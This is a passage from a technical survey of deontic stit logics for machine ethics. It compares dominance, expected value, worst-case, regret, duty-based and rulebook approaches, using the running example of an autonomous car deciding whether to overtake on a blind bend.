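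The argument also doesn't count against consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an action depends only on how good its consequences are. Horty's alternative uses the same values for the same histories but compares choices by dominance: one choice beats another if it is at least as good in every state and the reverse is not true. Bartha describes the theory as broadly utilitarian, and McNamara calls it "really consequentialist". The gambling problem is an even weaker objection to consequentialists who weigh probabilities, since expected value takes the bad histories into account along with the good ones. According to McNamara, Horty avoids expected value because he thinks probabilities are often unavailable or meaningless, especially when they concern what other agents will choose.

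Deriving duties from the best histories is harmless when all the histories within each choice have the same value, as they did for the robot in the burning building. A choice that contains a best history then contains nothing worse, so the best choices are those that lead to the best outcomes. When a choice contains both better and worse histories, as overtaking does, a consequentialist needs a further rule for comparing whole choices.

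## Rules that turn the value of worlds into the status of choices

Horty compares whole choices with the dominance rule, which gave rise to the most extensively studied deontic stit logic, according to *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics* (Lyon and van Berkel, 2024).

### The dominance rule

Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2021), in *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility*, give the formal definitions, which amount to five steps:

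1. List the states. A state is one combination of the choices of all other agents at the moment. The oncoming driver is the only other agent here, so there are two states: she stays away, {h1, h3, h5}, or she drives on, {h2, h4, h6}.
2. Compare two choices within one state. K′ is at least as good as K in state S if every history in both K′ and S is worth at least as much as every history in both K and S.
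3. Compare them across states. K′ dominates K if K′ is at least as good as K in every state and the reverse is not true.
4. Find the optimal choices. A choice is optimal if no available choice dominates it.
5. Read off the obligations. The agent ought to see to it that A if, for every optimal choice K,

K ⊆ |A|.

Waiting dominates reversing, because 7 is more than 5 and more than 3. Overtaking is better than waiting if the road is clear and worse if another car comes, so neither dominates the other. The same is true of overtaking and reversing. Overtaking and waiting are therefore the optimal choices, and together they contain h1, h2, h3 and h4. The car does not reverse on any of these histories, so it ought to see to it that it does not reverse. It has no duty to overtake and no duty to wait. It also has no duty to avoid a collision, because a collision occurs on h2.

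McNamara explains that Horty introduced states to capture "sure thing" reasoning, which a direct comparison of histories can miss. The direct comparison, which is how Pigozzi and van der Torre summarise Horty's ordering, checks whether every history in one choice is at least as good as every history in the other. Suppose the road is so narrow that the two cars have to squeeze past each other if the first car waits and the driver drives on, and that this history is worth only 4. Waiting is still better than reversing whatever the driver does, by 7 to 5 or by 4 to 3. But the direct comparison fails, because waiting can yield 4 while reversing can yield 5.

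If an agent has finitely many choices, at least one of them is optimal. Bentzen (2011), in *Deontic Reasoning with Incomplete Trust*, repeats Horty's proof. If every choice were dominated by another, one could keep moving to better choices forever without returning to an earlier one, which is impossible in a finite set. With infinitely many choices, there may be no optimal one. For example, if a car should stop as close as possible to a line without touching it, every stopping point has a better one just ahead. Horty's general definition handles this by requiring that every choice that does not guarantee A be dominated by one that does, and that everything at least as good as that dominating choice also guarantee A. The car then ought to stop within a metre of the line, although no particular stopping point is obligatory.

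The rule never gives two agents conflicting obligations. If the car ought to see to it that A and the driver ought to see to it that not-A, then the car has an optimal choice that guarantees A and the driver has one that guarantees not-A. These two choices share a history because the agents' choices are independent, so A would have to be both true and false on that history.

### Permission and prohibition

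Permission and prohibition are defined from obligation as in standard deontic logic, with optimal choices in place of ideal worlds. A is forbidden when it is false on every history in every optimal choice, and permitted when it is true on at least one such history. So a choice is permitted if it is optimal, forbidden if it is not, and obligatory if it is the only optimal one. In the car example, overtaking and waiting are each permitted, and reversing is forbidden.

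This definition surprisingly permits a collision, because the cars collide on h2, which belongs to an optimal choice. Lyon and van Berkel read the operator as permission to *see to it* that A, but the car cannot see to a collision. Sun (2011), in *Conditional Ought, a Game Theoretical Perspective*, reads it as permission to lead to a situation in which A is true, which fits the definition better. A stronger permission would require some optimal choice to guarantee A. The car would then have permission to overtake but not to see to a collision, and an engineer listing what a machine may do would probably want this stronger permission.

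### Judging a choice by the actual state

Horty contrasts his dominance rule with what he calls orthodox act utilitarianism, which compares choices only in the actual state. Under the orthodox rule, the car ought to overtake on h1, h3 and h5, where the road is clear, and wait on h2, h4 and h6, where another car comes. What it ought to do therefore depends on the driver's choice, whereas a dominance obligation is the same on every history through the moment.

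Pigozzi and van der Torre recount Horty's example of the difference, in which two drivers approach each other on a one-lane road. Each can swerve or continue, they cannot communicate, and they collide unless exactly one swerves. Dominance gives neither driver a duty to swerve or to continue. But if both continue and crash, under the orthodox rule each can truly say afterwards that he ought to have swerved.

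The orthodox rule seems better suited to hindsight than to decisions, because an agent who does not know the state cannot follow it. It can also forbid the choice that is sensible before the state is known. If the car had a fourth option, worth 8 when another car comes and 0 when the road is clear, the rule would forbid waiting in both states, since overtaking is better when the road is clear and the fourth option is better when another car comes. Yet if the two states are equally probable, waiting is worth 7 on average, against 5 for overtaking and 4 for the fourth option. Horty's later paper *Perspectival Act Utilitarianism* treats both definitions of right action as intuitively attractive and combines them in one theory, in which one can assess an action from different perspectives.

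### Obligations under a condition

The orthodox duty to wait when another car comes is a special case of a conditional obligation. To find out what an agent ought to do under a condition X, one discards the histories on which X is false and compares choices by the histories that remain. Sun found a flaw in Horty's method of comparison. If a choice has no histories left in some state, Horty's method treats it as both at least as good and at least as bad as any other choice there, because there is nothing to check.

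Sun's counterexample to transitivity also applies to the car. Let X be the condition that the driver stays away if and only if the car waits. Under X, only h2 (overtake, 0), h3 (wait, 7) and h6 (reverse, 3) remain. Overtaking and waiting no longer have a state in common, so each counts as at least as good as the other, and the same holds for waiting and reversing. If the ordering were transitive, overtaking would have to be at least as good as reversing. It is not, because both are possible when the driver drives on, and overtaking then has value 0 while reversing has value 3. In another of Sun's examples, three choices form a cycle in which each is better than the next, so none of them is optimal.

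Sun's repair compares two choices only in states that are compatible with X and with at least one of the choices, and it requires both choices to have a history left in each of those states. This makes the ordering transitive, and a finite set of choices always contains an optimal one. In the example, reversing now beats overtaking, but waiting can't be compared with either. The rule therefore still permits the car to reverse, even though under X reversing is certain to yield 3 and waiting 7.

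Sun also shows that a conditional obligation does not imply an obligation to make the corresponding conditional true. If another car comes, the car ought to wait, but it does not follow that the car ought to see to it that *if another car comes, it waits*. Overtaking is optimal, and on h2 another car comes and the car is not waiting. So an engineer who turns conditional obligations into rules that a machine must always satisfy may add requirements the logic does not support. A conditional obligation may even require something forbidden. Given that another car comes and the car does not wait, it ought to reverse, since 3 is more than 0, but reversing is still forbidden when no condition applies.

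### Expected value and the worst case

If probabilities are available, one can rank choices by their expected value, which is the average of their values weighted by probability. Let p be the probability that the road is clear. The expected values are:

- overtake: 10p + 0(1 − p) = 10p
- wait: 7
- reverse: 5p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + 2p

Overtaking is the only optimal choice if p is above 0.7, waiting is the only optimal choice if p is below 0.7, and both are optimal if p is exactly 0.7. Reversing is never optimal because it is never worth more than 5. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024), in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, use a rule of this kind in their logic of Expected Act Utilitarianism. In that logic, an agent ought to see to it that something is true if every choice with the highest expected value guarantees it.

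Unlike dominance, this rule takes account of how bad a collision is. If a collision is worth −100 instead of 0, overtaking is worth 10p − 100(1 − p), which exceeds 7 only if p is above 107/110, or about 0.973. If a collision is worth minus one million, the threshold is about 0.999997. Dominance gives the same result in all these cases, because overtaking is still better if the road is clear. Unlike the Meinong-Chisholm analysis, dominance doesn't oblige the car to overtake, but it permits overtaking on a blind bend however terrible a collision would be.

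The worst-case rule, which decision theorists call maximin, is more cautious. It ranks choices by their lowest value, which is 0 for overtaking, 7 for waiting and 3 for reversing, so the car ought to wait. Because the rule ignores probabilities, this holds even if the road is almost certainly clear. In its simple form, the rule can also conflict with dominance. If the worst result of overtaking were 7 instead of 0, overtaking would dominate waiting, but the rule would permit both because their worst cases would be equal. Bartha avoids this by comparing worst cases only when neither choice dominates the other.

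Pigozzi and van der Torre also mention minimal regret. The regret of a choice in a state is the difference between its value and the best value available in that state. Waiting has a regret of 3 if the road is clear and 0 if another car comes, so its greatest regret is 3. The greatest regret is 7 for overtaking and 5 for reversing, so this rule also requires the car to wait.

| Rule | Collision worth 0 | Collision worth −100 |
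|---|---|---|
| Dominance | May overtake or wait, must not reverse | The same |
| Orthodox | Overtake if the road is in fact clear, otherwise wait | The same |
| Expected value | Overtake if p is above 0.7, wait if p is below | Overtake if p is above about 0.973, wait if p is below |
| Worst case | Wait | Wait |
| Minimal regret | Wait | Wait |

### Too few obligations

McNamara's main complaint about dominance is that it yields far too few obligations. Suppose you have promised to be somewhere and can only get there by driving. At every junction another driver could jump the lights and kill you. If that happened, staying at home would be better, so driving does not dominate staying at home, and under this rule you have no obligation to keep the appointment. The same reasoning removes most duties that depend on other people's behaviour.

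A defender of the dominance rule can answer that it is meant to be weak. If one choice dominates another, it also has the higher expected value, as long as every history has nonzero probability and the agent's choice does not affect the state. Expected value therefore rules out every choice that dominance rules out, whatever the exact probabilities are. Two engineers who disagree about how often the road is clear can still agree that the car must not reverse. McNamara accepts Horty's account of what is reasonable for someone who knows only what the dominance models contain, but he objects that in ordinary life we evidently rely on something more, or something else, that nobody has worked out.

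Bentzen suggests that trust can sometimes guide a choice when dominance alone cannot. In one of his examples, a victim held up by a criminal must decide whether to resist, while another man decides whether to help. The best outcome is that the victim resists and the man helps, and the worst is that the victim resists alone. For the other man, helping dominates not helping. Neither of the victim's choices dominates the other, but if he trusts the man not to make a dominated choice, he can ignore the histories in which the man doesn't help, and he ought to resist. The same reasoning can extend to cases where one person trusts another to trust her in turn.

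This answers McNamara's example if jumping the lights is worse for the other drivers whatever anyone else does. In the overtaking example, the values in the table of histories make staying away better for the oncoming driver if the car overtakes (10 against 0) or reverses (5 against 3), and equally good if it waits, so staying away dominates driving on. A car that trusts her to stay away should ignore h2, h4 and h6, and then it ought to overtake. Bentzen assumes that the agents agree on the values and that they all know this. A driver who comes round a bend without knowing that a car is about to pull out meets neither condition, so trusting her to stay away could be fatal.

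### Probabilities and scales

Expected value gives more guidance but requires more information. Horty's doubts about assigning probabilities to other people's choices are reasonable, but the rule does not need an exact probability. If a sensor shows only that p is between 0.8 and 0.95, the car ought to overtake if a collision has a value of 0 and ought to wait if a collision has a value of −100.

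What an agent ought to do also depends on which probabilities are used. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen take them from the agent's beliefs, whereas Shea-Blymyer and Abbas take them from a model of how the environment behaves. Suppose the car believes that the road is clear with probability 0.9, but it is actually clear only half the time. Overtaking is worth 9 according to the car's beliefs, so it ought to overtake, but only 5 according to the actual frequency, so it ought to wait.

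Bartha has proposed a compromise that uses probabilities only for well-understood chance processes such as coin tosses. He first extends Horty's notion of a state, which consists only of other agents' choices. If a randomly timed signal controlled whether another car came in the narrow-road case, there would be only one state in Horty's sense, and waiting would no longer dominate reversing. Bartha restores the dominance by counting chance processes as part of the state if they operate at the same moment as the choice and independently of it.

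Bartha then adds probabilities to the theory and compares expected values. This doesn't require an exact value for every outcome. If a gamble on a fair coin yields at least 9 for a win and at least 2 for a loss, its expected value is at least 5.5, so an agent who would otherwise keep 5 ought to gamble. Bartha leaves other agents out of this part of the theory, so it would help a car at a random signal, but not one facing a driver who makes her own choices.

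Expected value also requires a meaningful scale. Dominance and the worst-case rule depend only on which histories are better than which, and Bentzen notes that his models use only this ordering. If we square the values, 10, 7, 5, 3 and 0 become 100, 49, 25, 9 and 0. The order stays the same, so those two rules give the same results. But the expected-value threshold for overtaking falls from 0.7 to 0.49, and minimal regret now favours overtaking, whose greatest regret is 49, against 51 for waiting. Anyone who applies expected value or minimal regret to the original values therefore needs more than a ranking of outcomes. They have to defend the claim that a safe pass is better than waiting by 3/7 of the amount by which waiting is better than a collision.

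### When the other driver reacts

Dominance reasoning assumes that the driver would do the same whichever choice the car made. In the narrow-road case, waiting is worth 7 if the driver stays away and 4 if the driver drives on, while reversing is worth 5 and 3, so waiting dominates. But if the driver can see the car, and stays away when it reverses and drives on when it waits, then reversing yields 5 and waiting yields 4. Reversing is then better, even though dominance reasoning rules it out.

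Horty can reply that a driver who reacts to the car chooses at a later moment, so her choice is not part of the state. In the corrected model there is only one state when the car chooses, so the rule compares every history of waiting with every history of reversing. Since 4 is less than 5, waiting does not dominate reversing, and the rule no longer forbids reversing. The correction removes the bad advice but leaves the car with even less guidance. With the original values, waiting still dominates reversing, because 7 is more than both 5 and 3.

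### Ross's paradox

A different problem affects every rule that defines obligation as what all optimal choices guarantee. If a choice guarantees A, it also guarantees anything that A implies, so whatever follows from something obligatory is also obligatory. Under the worst-case rule, the car ought to wait, so it also ought to see to it that it waits or rams the oncoming car. This is called Ross's paradox, after the legal philosopher Alf Ross, whose example was that if one ought to post a letter, one ought to post it or burn it.

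Replacing the Chellas stit with the deliberative stit does not help. You could leave the letter in a drawer, so it is not settled that you will post or burn it.

Pigozzi and van der Torre report that logicians typically blame the word "or". In ordinary speech, telling someone to post or burn a letter suggests that either will do, but in logic it means only that at least one of the two must happen. The original duty to post the letter remains in force, so burning it is still forbidden. This reply seems adequate as long as a machine considers all its obligations together. If a programmer took only the duty to wait or ram the other car and treated it as a list of options, the machine might ram the car.

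Permission works similarly. The car may overtake, so by the definition above it is also permitted that the car overtakes or reverses. Someone who heard this would assume that reversing was allowed, although dominance forbids it.

### Who supplies the values

All these rules start from numbers that somebody has to provide. In Horty's theory, each history has one value, which is the same for everyone. Bartha objects that this assumes each individual's welfare coincides with society's, which he thinks only a utilitarian could justify. Because everyone shares the same values, if a group's joint choice is optimal under the orthodox rule, so is each member's part in it. This rules out prisoner's dilemmas, in which each person does better by not cooperating, but everyone is worse off when nobody cooperates than when everybody does.

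Bartha would let values vary between agents or groups and replace the numbers with rankings that may leave some histories incomparable. He thinks the framework could then represent contractarian ethics, which bases morality on what people could agree to. Sun's logic adopts part of this proposal by giving each group its own values, so that an obligation specifies both who must act and in whose interest.

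Counting different people's interests can change the verdict. Suppose the vehicle waiting to overtake is a heavy lorry whose crew would be unhurt in a collision and still get past. Someone who considered only the crew might value the collision at 8. Overtaking would then dominate waiting, since 10 and 8 are both more than 7, and the lorry would have a duty to overtake. The derivation would be valid, and nothing in the logic would show that the values left out the person in the other car.

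Dominance is at least insensitive to small errors in the values. In the overtaking example, it gives the same verdict for any collision value below 7. Expected value responds to every change in the numbers, so mistakes in them matter more. With either rule, people can derive the machine's obligations before deploying it and compare them with their own moral judgement. If the obligations included a duty to ram another vehicle, that would be good evidence that the values were wrong.

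It is less clear how to correct them. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas describe a drone that carries hazardous material to a hospital. It earns 10 points at the hospital and loses 1 point everywhere else, so the shortest route is best, but the designers also want it to avoid a children's playground. The designers could adjust the points until it does. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas worry that such adjustments become more arbitrary as moral conflicts multiply, so they give the drone an explicit obligation to avoid the playground with high probability. That makes the trade-off easier to see, but the obligation no longer follows from the values, and whoever imposes it has to justify it on other grounds.

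## Ethical status from duties and ideals instead of numbers

A designer who already knows what a machine must not do can start from that duty without assigning numerical values. *A Neutral Temporal Deontic STIT Logic* gives two reasons for wanting a logic that allows this: moral problems are usually hard to quantify, and each available way of assigning utilities raises its own puzzles. Van Berkel and Lyon therefore put the ideals directly into the model, as standard deontic logic does, but with a separate set of ideal worlds for each agent.

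### Tying ideals to choices

In the overtaking example there is one world for each history, so h1 to h6 can stand for the worlds. With Ideal for the set of worlds that are ideal for the car, it ought to be the case for the car that A when

Ideal ⊆ |A|.

This looks like the rule about the best histories, and on its own it would have the same faults. Van Berkel and Lyon add conditions on the ideal worlds, which a modeller can adopt separately:

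- The ideal worlds are the same from the standpoint of every world at the moment.
- The agent has at least one ideal world.
- Every ideal world belongs to the moment, so it can still come about.
- If a world is ideal, so is every other world in the same choice of the agent.
- At least one choice contains only ideal worlds.

Their weakest logic requires only that the ideals be the same throughout the moment, while Horty's dominance logic satisfies all the conditions. The condition on whole choices matters most for the car. The Meinong-Chisholm analysis went wrong because overtaking contained both the best history and the worst, and this condition rules out such mixtures. When it holds, "it ought to be the case for the car that A" is equivalent to "the car ought to see to it that A".

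Suppose a blind bend hides the oncoming lane, and the road behind the car is empty. A modeller might first count every world without a collision as ideal, which gives {h1, h3, h4, h5, h6}. It then ought to be the case for the car that there is no collision, but overtaking is still permitted, because the car overtakes in h1. The set also violates the condition on whole choices, because h2 is not ideal but belongs to the same choice as h1.

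A duty not to endanger others is stricter than a duty not to collide. Pulling out on a blind bend exposes other people to danger even if nobody turns out to be coming, so the car breaches the duty in h1 as well as in h2. The ideal worlds are then

Ideal = {h3, h4, h5, h6}.

This set satisfies every condition. Overtaking is forbidden, waiting and reversing are both permitted, and the car ought to see to it that the cars do not collide. Under dominance, overtaking was permitted and reversing was forbidden. The duty does not depend on probabilities, so it forbids overtaking even if the road is clear 999 times in 1,000, and it gives the car no reason to prefer waiting to reversing.

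The same verdicts follow if each ideal world is given the value 1 and every other world 0. Waiting and reversing are then worth 1 in both states and overtaking is worth 0, so dominance forbids overtaking. *A Neutral Temporal Deontic STIT Logic* shows more generally how to turn its models into utilitarian ones without changing which formulas are valid. Leaving out utilities therefore does not change the theorems, but the modeller now has to supply and defend a list of acceptable choices instead of numbers.

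The same paper argues that two-valued scales can cause trouble once the logic includes time. This could happen in the car example if the car has already pulled out but can still return to its lane. Every history that remains open then has the value 0, so returning scores no better than staying out. A modeller who specifies ideals directly can supply a new set at each moment, and can count returning as ideal once the car has pulled out.

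### Ten readings of "ought implies can"

Most philosophers accept some version of the principle that an agent can do whatever it ought to do, but they disagree about what "can" means. Van Berkel and Lyon compare ten readings in a paper that first appeared in July 2021, in the proceedings of the DEON 2020/2021 conference. Each reading adds a condition that must hold whenever A is obligatory for an agent:

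| "Ought" implies | Condition | Duty that this rules out for the car |
|---|---|---|
| Logical possibility | Not-A is not also obligatory for the agent | To wait, if it also has a duty not to wait |
| Actual possibility | A is true in some world at the moment | To have stayed at home this morning |
| Ability | Some choice of the agent guarantees A | To pass safely |
| Violability | A is false in some world at the moment | To have set out this morning |
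| Refrainability | The agent can see to it that it does not see to it that A | To have set out this morning |
| Opportunity | A is true in some worlds and false in others | Any duty about whether it set out |
| Ability and opportunity | Some choice guarantees A, and A is false in some world | To pass safely, or to have set out |
| Control | One choice guarantees A and another guarantees not-A | To avoid a collision |
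| Normative possibility | It ought to be the case for the agent that A is possible | None of the above |
| Normative ability | It ought to be the case for the agent that it can guarantee A | None of the above |

Horty's logic implies the ability reading, which still allows empty duties, such as a duty to see to it that 2 + 2 = 4. The control reading seems too strong. None of the car's choices guarantees a collision, so under this reading the car could not have a duty to avoid one, although it could have a duty not to endanger others. Van Berkel and Lyon do not choose between the readings. For a machine, combining ability and opportunity seems most sensible, because it excludes both duties the machine cannot fulfil and duties it cannot breach.

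In the timeless logic, refrainability is equivalent to violability, although it sounds stricter because it requires that the agent itself be able to fall short. A duty to open a window, for example, is violable if a gust of wind may close the window, even if no one decides to neglect the duty. The two conditions are equivalent because, if A is false in some world, the choice that contains this world does not guarantee A, so an agent who makes that choice refrains from seeing to it that A.

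The conditions on ideal worlds determine which readings hold. If there is always an ideal world, obligations are logically consistent. If the ideal worlds also lie within the moment, whatever is obligatory is actually possible. If at least one choice also contains only ideal worlds, the agent is able to do whatever is obligatory. The ability reading therefore implies the logical and actual possibility readings.

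The readings that require A to be avoidable need a different treatment, because every theorem is obligatory in the basic logic. Van Berkel and Lyon define a narrower obligation that holds only if A could be false or, for control, only if the agent could guarantee that A is false. This makes part of each principle true by definition, and they concede that the solution may look ad hoc. Van Berkel returns to the ten readings in *A Logical Analysis of Normative Reasoning* (2023), using a non-normal modal logic, a kind of logic in which theorems need not be obligatory.

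The two normative readings allow duties that the agent cannot yet fulfil. A hospital robot without a key to the medicine cupboard may still have a duty to give a patient medication, as long as the ideal worlds can lie outside the moment. Under the normative ability reading, the robot then ought to be able to give it. That would give the hospital a reason to issue a key, though it would not help the robot decide what to do now.

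### Duty first, values second

When a duty permits both waiting and reversing, a machine can use values to choose between them. *A Model for Regulating of Ethical Preferences in Machine Ethics* (Baniasadi, Parent and colleagues, 2018) combines duties and values in a logic called E-STIT. Its inputs are the agents, their choices and two rankings of the worlds, one from duties and one from utilities. If several agents are involved, the utility of a world is the average of their utilities. The user decides which ranking comes first, and the other only breaks ties. The logic then compares whole choices and derives obligations from the optimal ones, as Horty's does.

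The first case, taken from Bringsjord and colleagues, is set in an intensive care unit. One robot could end a patient's life to provide organs for others, and a second robot could delay another patient's expensive pain medication to save money. The duty ranking puts the outcome with neither harm first, the two outcomes with one harm tied for second, and the outcome with both harms last.

| First robot | Second robot | Average utility | Rank with duty first |
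|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the patient alive | Delivers the medication | 0 | 1 |
| Keeps the patient alive | Delays it | 1 | 2 |
| Ends the patient's life | Delivers it | 0.5 | 3 |
| Ends the patient's life | Delays it | 1.5 | 4 |

Baniasadi and colleagues conclude that when duty comes first, the first robot ought to keep its patient alive and the second ought to deliver the medication. When utility comes first, the recommendations reverse, so the robots would kill one patient and leave the other in pain.

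The verdict on the second robot does not follow from the comparison they define, which directly compares all the outcomes of two choices. Delivering the medication can lead to the outcome ranked third, while delaying it can lead to the one ranked second, so neither choice is better by this comparison. The verdict does follow from Horty's comparison within states, because delivering is better than delaying whatever the first robot does.

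Their formal definition of the combined ranking also conflicts with the tie-break. Under this definition, one world is at least as good as another if *either* ranking places it at least as high. In the hospital case, this would make all four outcomes equally good and permit the robots to do anything. The verdicts they report depend on the tie-break instead.

In the second case, a fire alarm goes off without any sign of fire just when a care robot should give an elderly woman her medicine. With duty first, the robot gives her the medicine and then deals with the alarm. In the third case, a bus veers into the lane of a car on a bridge. The car can drive off the bridge, hit the bus head-on or try to squeeze past. With utility first, it ought to drive off the bridge. With duty first, that obligation disappears because the duty ranking favours squeezing past. Baniasadi and colleagues do not explain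 why they give squeezing past the lowest utility, below even a head-on crash that is certain to happen.

Baniasadi and colleagues run the cases in IDP, a system for storing knowledge and reasoning from it. The user enters the definitions of the logic and describes a particular case: its worlds, choices, duty ranks and utilities. IDP then completes the model and answers queries about which obligations hold. The case and the list of formulas must both be finite. The cases show that a computer can apply such a logic, but they don't test its moral quality, because the researchers supply both rankings by hand and disclaim any authority over them.

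In the overtaking example, if duty comes first, the duty not to endanger others ranks overtaking last and the values then rank waiting above reversing, so the car ought to wait. If the values come first, the duty can only break ties. The only tie is between the two histories on which the car waits, and neither breaches the duty, so the car may overtake or wait, as under dominance.

### Ranking rules instead of weighting them

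Real vehicles have many duties, and they can breach a duty to a greater or lesser degree. A rulebook, as *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019) defines it, is a set of rules with an order of priority. Each rule r measures how badly an outcome x violates it, written r(x). *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) gives the comparison: x is at least as good as y if, for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a rule r′ of higher priority with

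r′(x) < r′(y).

An outcome that does worse than another on one rule can still rank higher, but only if it does better on a more important rule. According to *Approximate Multi-Objective Search Under Rulebooks* (2026), this ordering never produces cycles, unlike Horty's comparison of choices under a condition.

One rule may outrank another, the two may have equal rank, or they may be incomparable. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) gives avoiding collisions and using turn signals correctly as an example of strict priority. It also says that the usual weighted sums correspond to rules of equal rank. But if all rules have equal rank, then under the comparison above, one outcome is better than another only when it is no worse on any rule. A designer still has to add weights to trade rules off against each other.

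In *Iowa State Researchers Develop Priority-Ranking Framework To Guide Robot Rule Conflicts*, the journalist Clarence Oxford (2026) reports on a version of rulebooks that Tichakorn Wongpiromsarn, Konstantin Slutsky and Emilio Frazzoli published in *IEEE Transactions on Robotics* on 11 February 2026. Their paper, *Formal Specification and Control Synthesis of Autonomous Robots Using Rulebooks*, responds to problems with two common designs. A weighted score lets enough efficiency offset a loss of safety. Absolute constraints prevent this but fail when every option violates one, for example when a car must either brake and risk hitting a pedestrian or swerve and risk hitting oncoming traffic. A rulebook ranks rules by priority, so it can still compare how badly each option violates the top rule. Regulators could fix the highest rules and let manufacturers add lower ones, and courts could check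 afterwards whether a robot had followed the stated priorities.

In a stit model with ideals, by contrast, the modeller would have to call one of the car's two options ideal or give up the condition that an ideal choice is always available. Rulebooks have a corresponding weakness, because under strict priority even the smallest improvement on a higher rule outweighs any loss on a lower one. If the top rule measured the probability of a collision, a car might never have sufficient reason to drive.

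Rulebooks also rank outcomes, so they don't always determine which choice is best when a choice has several possible outcomes. Suppose the car's first rule is to avoid collisions and its second is to avoid delay, and that reversing causes more delay than waiting. The best history is h1, followed by those on which the car waits, those on which it reverses, and finally h2. Overtaking again contains both the best history and the worst, so a designer still needs dominance, expected risk or some other rule to judge it. If the first rule is instead to endanger nobody, the car violates it on both h1 and h2, and waiting dominates the other two choices.

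### Following a table and reasoning about ethics

Whichever of these methods a car uses, someone has given it the ideals, ranks or values it applies. Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018), in *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*, argue that a machine is only implicitly ethical if it is given a table of utilities and calculates the best action. They compare it to a calculator, which maximises the utility of correct arithmetic without reasoning about ethics. A person who always miscalculates may still be an explicit utilitarian, because she is trying to apply utilitarian principles. Even a machine that infers the utilities itself remains only implicitly ethical if the inference involves no autonomy.

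In this account, "ethical" means meeting people's expectations. An implicit agent meets an expectation because it is unable to violate it. Explicit agency requires that observers have a theory of ethical action that predicts the agent's behaviour better than any known rival, and that nobody can guarantee the agent will always act ethically. A hypothetical example is a floor-cleaning robot that generally avoids pushing toddlers down the stairs because it reasons about the consequences, although its manufacturer cannot promise that it never will.

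Their formal definition is not stated in stit. It uses a plain set of available actions, with no histories, no other agents and no operator for seeing to it that something is the case. An agent is explicitly ethical in a situation if it meets three conditions:

1. If it regards an action as permitted, it regards every action that is ethically equivalent, by people's expectations, as permitted too.
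2. If it treats two actions as equivalent, people's expectations permit both or neither.
3. At least one available action violates those expectations without being evidence of a defect.

The actions an implicit agent permits are all ethically equivalent, and people's expectations permit them too. Anything else the agent might do is evidence of a defect. No agent can be both, because expectations never permit a defective action, so an implicit agent permits exactly what people expect it to permit. Every violation is then a defect, which contradicts the third condition.

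A stit-based car could meet the first two conditions. Suppose people expect it not to endanger anyone and regard waiting and reversing as equivalent. A car that takes its ideals from the duty not to endanger anyone groups the three choices as people do. A car that follows dominance does not, because it permits waiting and forbids reversing. A car that uses E-STIT with duty first does not either, unless people also expect it not to reverse needlessly.

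Whether the car meets the third condition depends on what its makers can guarantee. If engineers have proved that it never overtakes on a blind bend, doing so would be a defect, and the car is an implicit agent. The proofs that Bringsjord and colleagues want before deployment would therefore count against explicit agency. But a manufacturer could give the car a fixed table of permitted choices and promise nothing about whether it will follow the table. Overtaking on a blind bend would then not be evidence of a defect, and the car could meet all three conditions without any additional reasoning. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues call their classification preliminary, but leaving autonomy out of the formal definition is a serious gap, because their objection was about autonomy.

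The informal objection applies to a table of ideals as much as to a table of utilities, though it is less clear that engineers should be concerned by it. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues think explicit agency is needed when, for instance, a car should break a traffic rule to prevent a serious accident. A stit model can represent this if the modeller has foreseen the case and counted breaking the rule as ideal at that moment. If nobody has foreseen it, the logic provides no way to work out what the ideals should be.

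## What the agent knows when it chooses

Horty's dominance rule makes allowance for the oncoming driver because her choice is still open when the car chooses. Suppose instead that her choice is already behind her. Either she has stayed away or she is a hundred metres beyond the bend, and the car can't tell which. The model now needs two moments instead of one moment with two states:

| The car's choice | m1: the lane is empty | m2: another car is coming |
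|---|---|---|
| Overtake | h1, worth 10 | h2, worth 0 |
| Wait | h3, worth 7 | h4, worth 7 |
| Reverse | h5, worth 5 | h6, worth 3 |

The values are the same as before and the car knows no more, but the dominance rule gives different verdicts. At m1 overtaking is the only optimal choice, so the car ought to overtake, while at m2 it ought to wait. If the lane is empty, the car has a duty to overtake that it cannot recognise. A control engineer cannot use such a duty, so the model needs to represent what the agent knows.

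### Adding knowledge to the model

Call a moment together with a history through it a situation. A knowledge relation links the situations that an agent cannot tell apart, and the agent knows that A in a situation if A is true in every situation linked to it. In symbols, with Linked(s) for the situations linked to s and |A| for those in which A is true, the condition is

Linked(s) ⊆ |A|.

The relation is an equivalence relation, so it links every situation to itself, and nobody can know something false. In the example, it links h1 at m1 with h2 at m2, h3 with h4, and h5 with h6. The car therefore knows what it is doing but not whether the lane is empty. When it waits, it knows the outcome is worth 7, but when it overtakes, it does not know whether it will crash.

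*A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2019) adds two conditions. Under the "own action condition", an agent cannot distinguish between histories that belong to the same choice, so it sees to everything it knows. This includes even settled facts, such as the car's having set out this morning, because under the Chellas stit an agent already sees to whatever is settled. The condition is useful because it rules out foreknowledge. If the driver chooses at the same moment as the car, the car can't know what she will do.

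The other condition, uniformity, requires that if an agent cannot tell two moments apart, each history at one must have a counterpart at the other that the agent cannot distinguish from it. Otherwise the agent could work out which moment it was at from its list of options. For instance, a car that could reverse only when the lane was empty could find out whether the lane was empty by checking whether it could reverse.

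### Three bets on a hidden coin

Simply putting knowledge and the dominance rule side by side does not work well. Broersen and Ramírez Abarca show this in *Formalising Oughts and Practical Knowledge without Resorting to Action Types* (2018), using three puzzles from John Horty and Eric Pacuit. In each, a fair coin has already landed, but the agent cannot see it. The numbers are her winnings in euros.

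| Case | Choice | Coin shows heads | Coin shows tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bet heads | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | Bet tails | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | Refrain | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | Bet heads | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | Refrain | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | Bet heads | 10 | 0 |
| 3 | Bet tails | 0 | 10 |

In case 1, she ought to bet heads if the coin shows heads and tails if it shows tails. Either way she ought to gamble, and because this is true in every situation she cannot rule out, she *knows* that she ought to gamble, even though any bet she makes may leave her with nothing. The original gambling problem arose from looking only at the best history. Dominance solved it when the result was still open, but once the coin has landed, the theory again gives her an unwanted duty to gamble.

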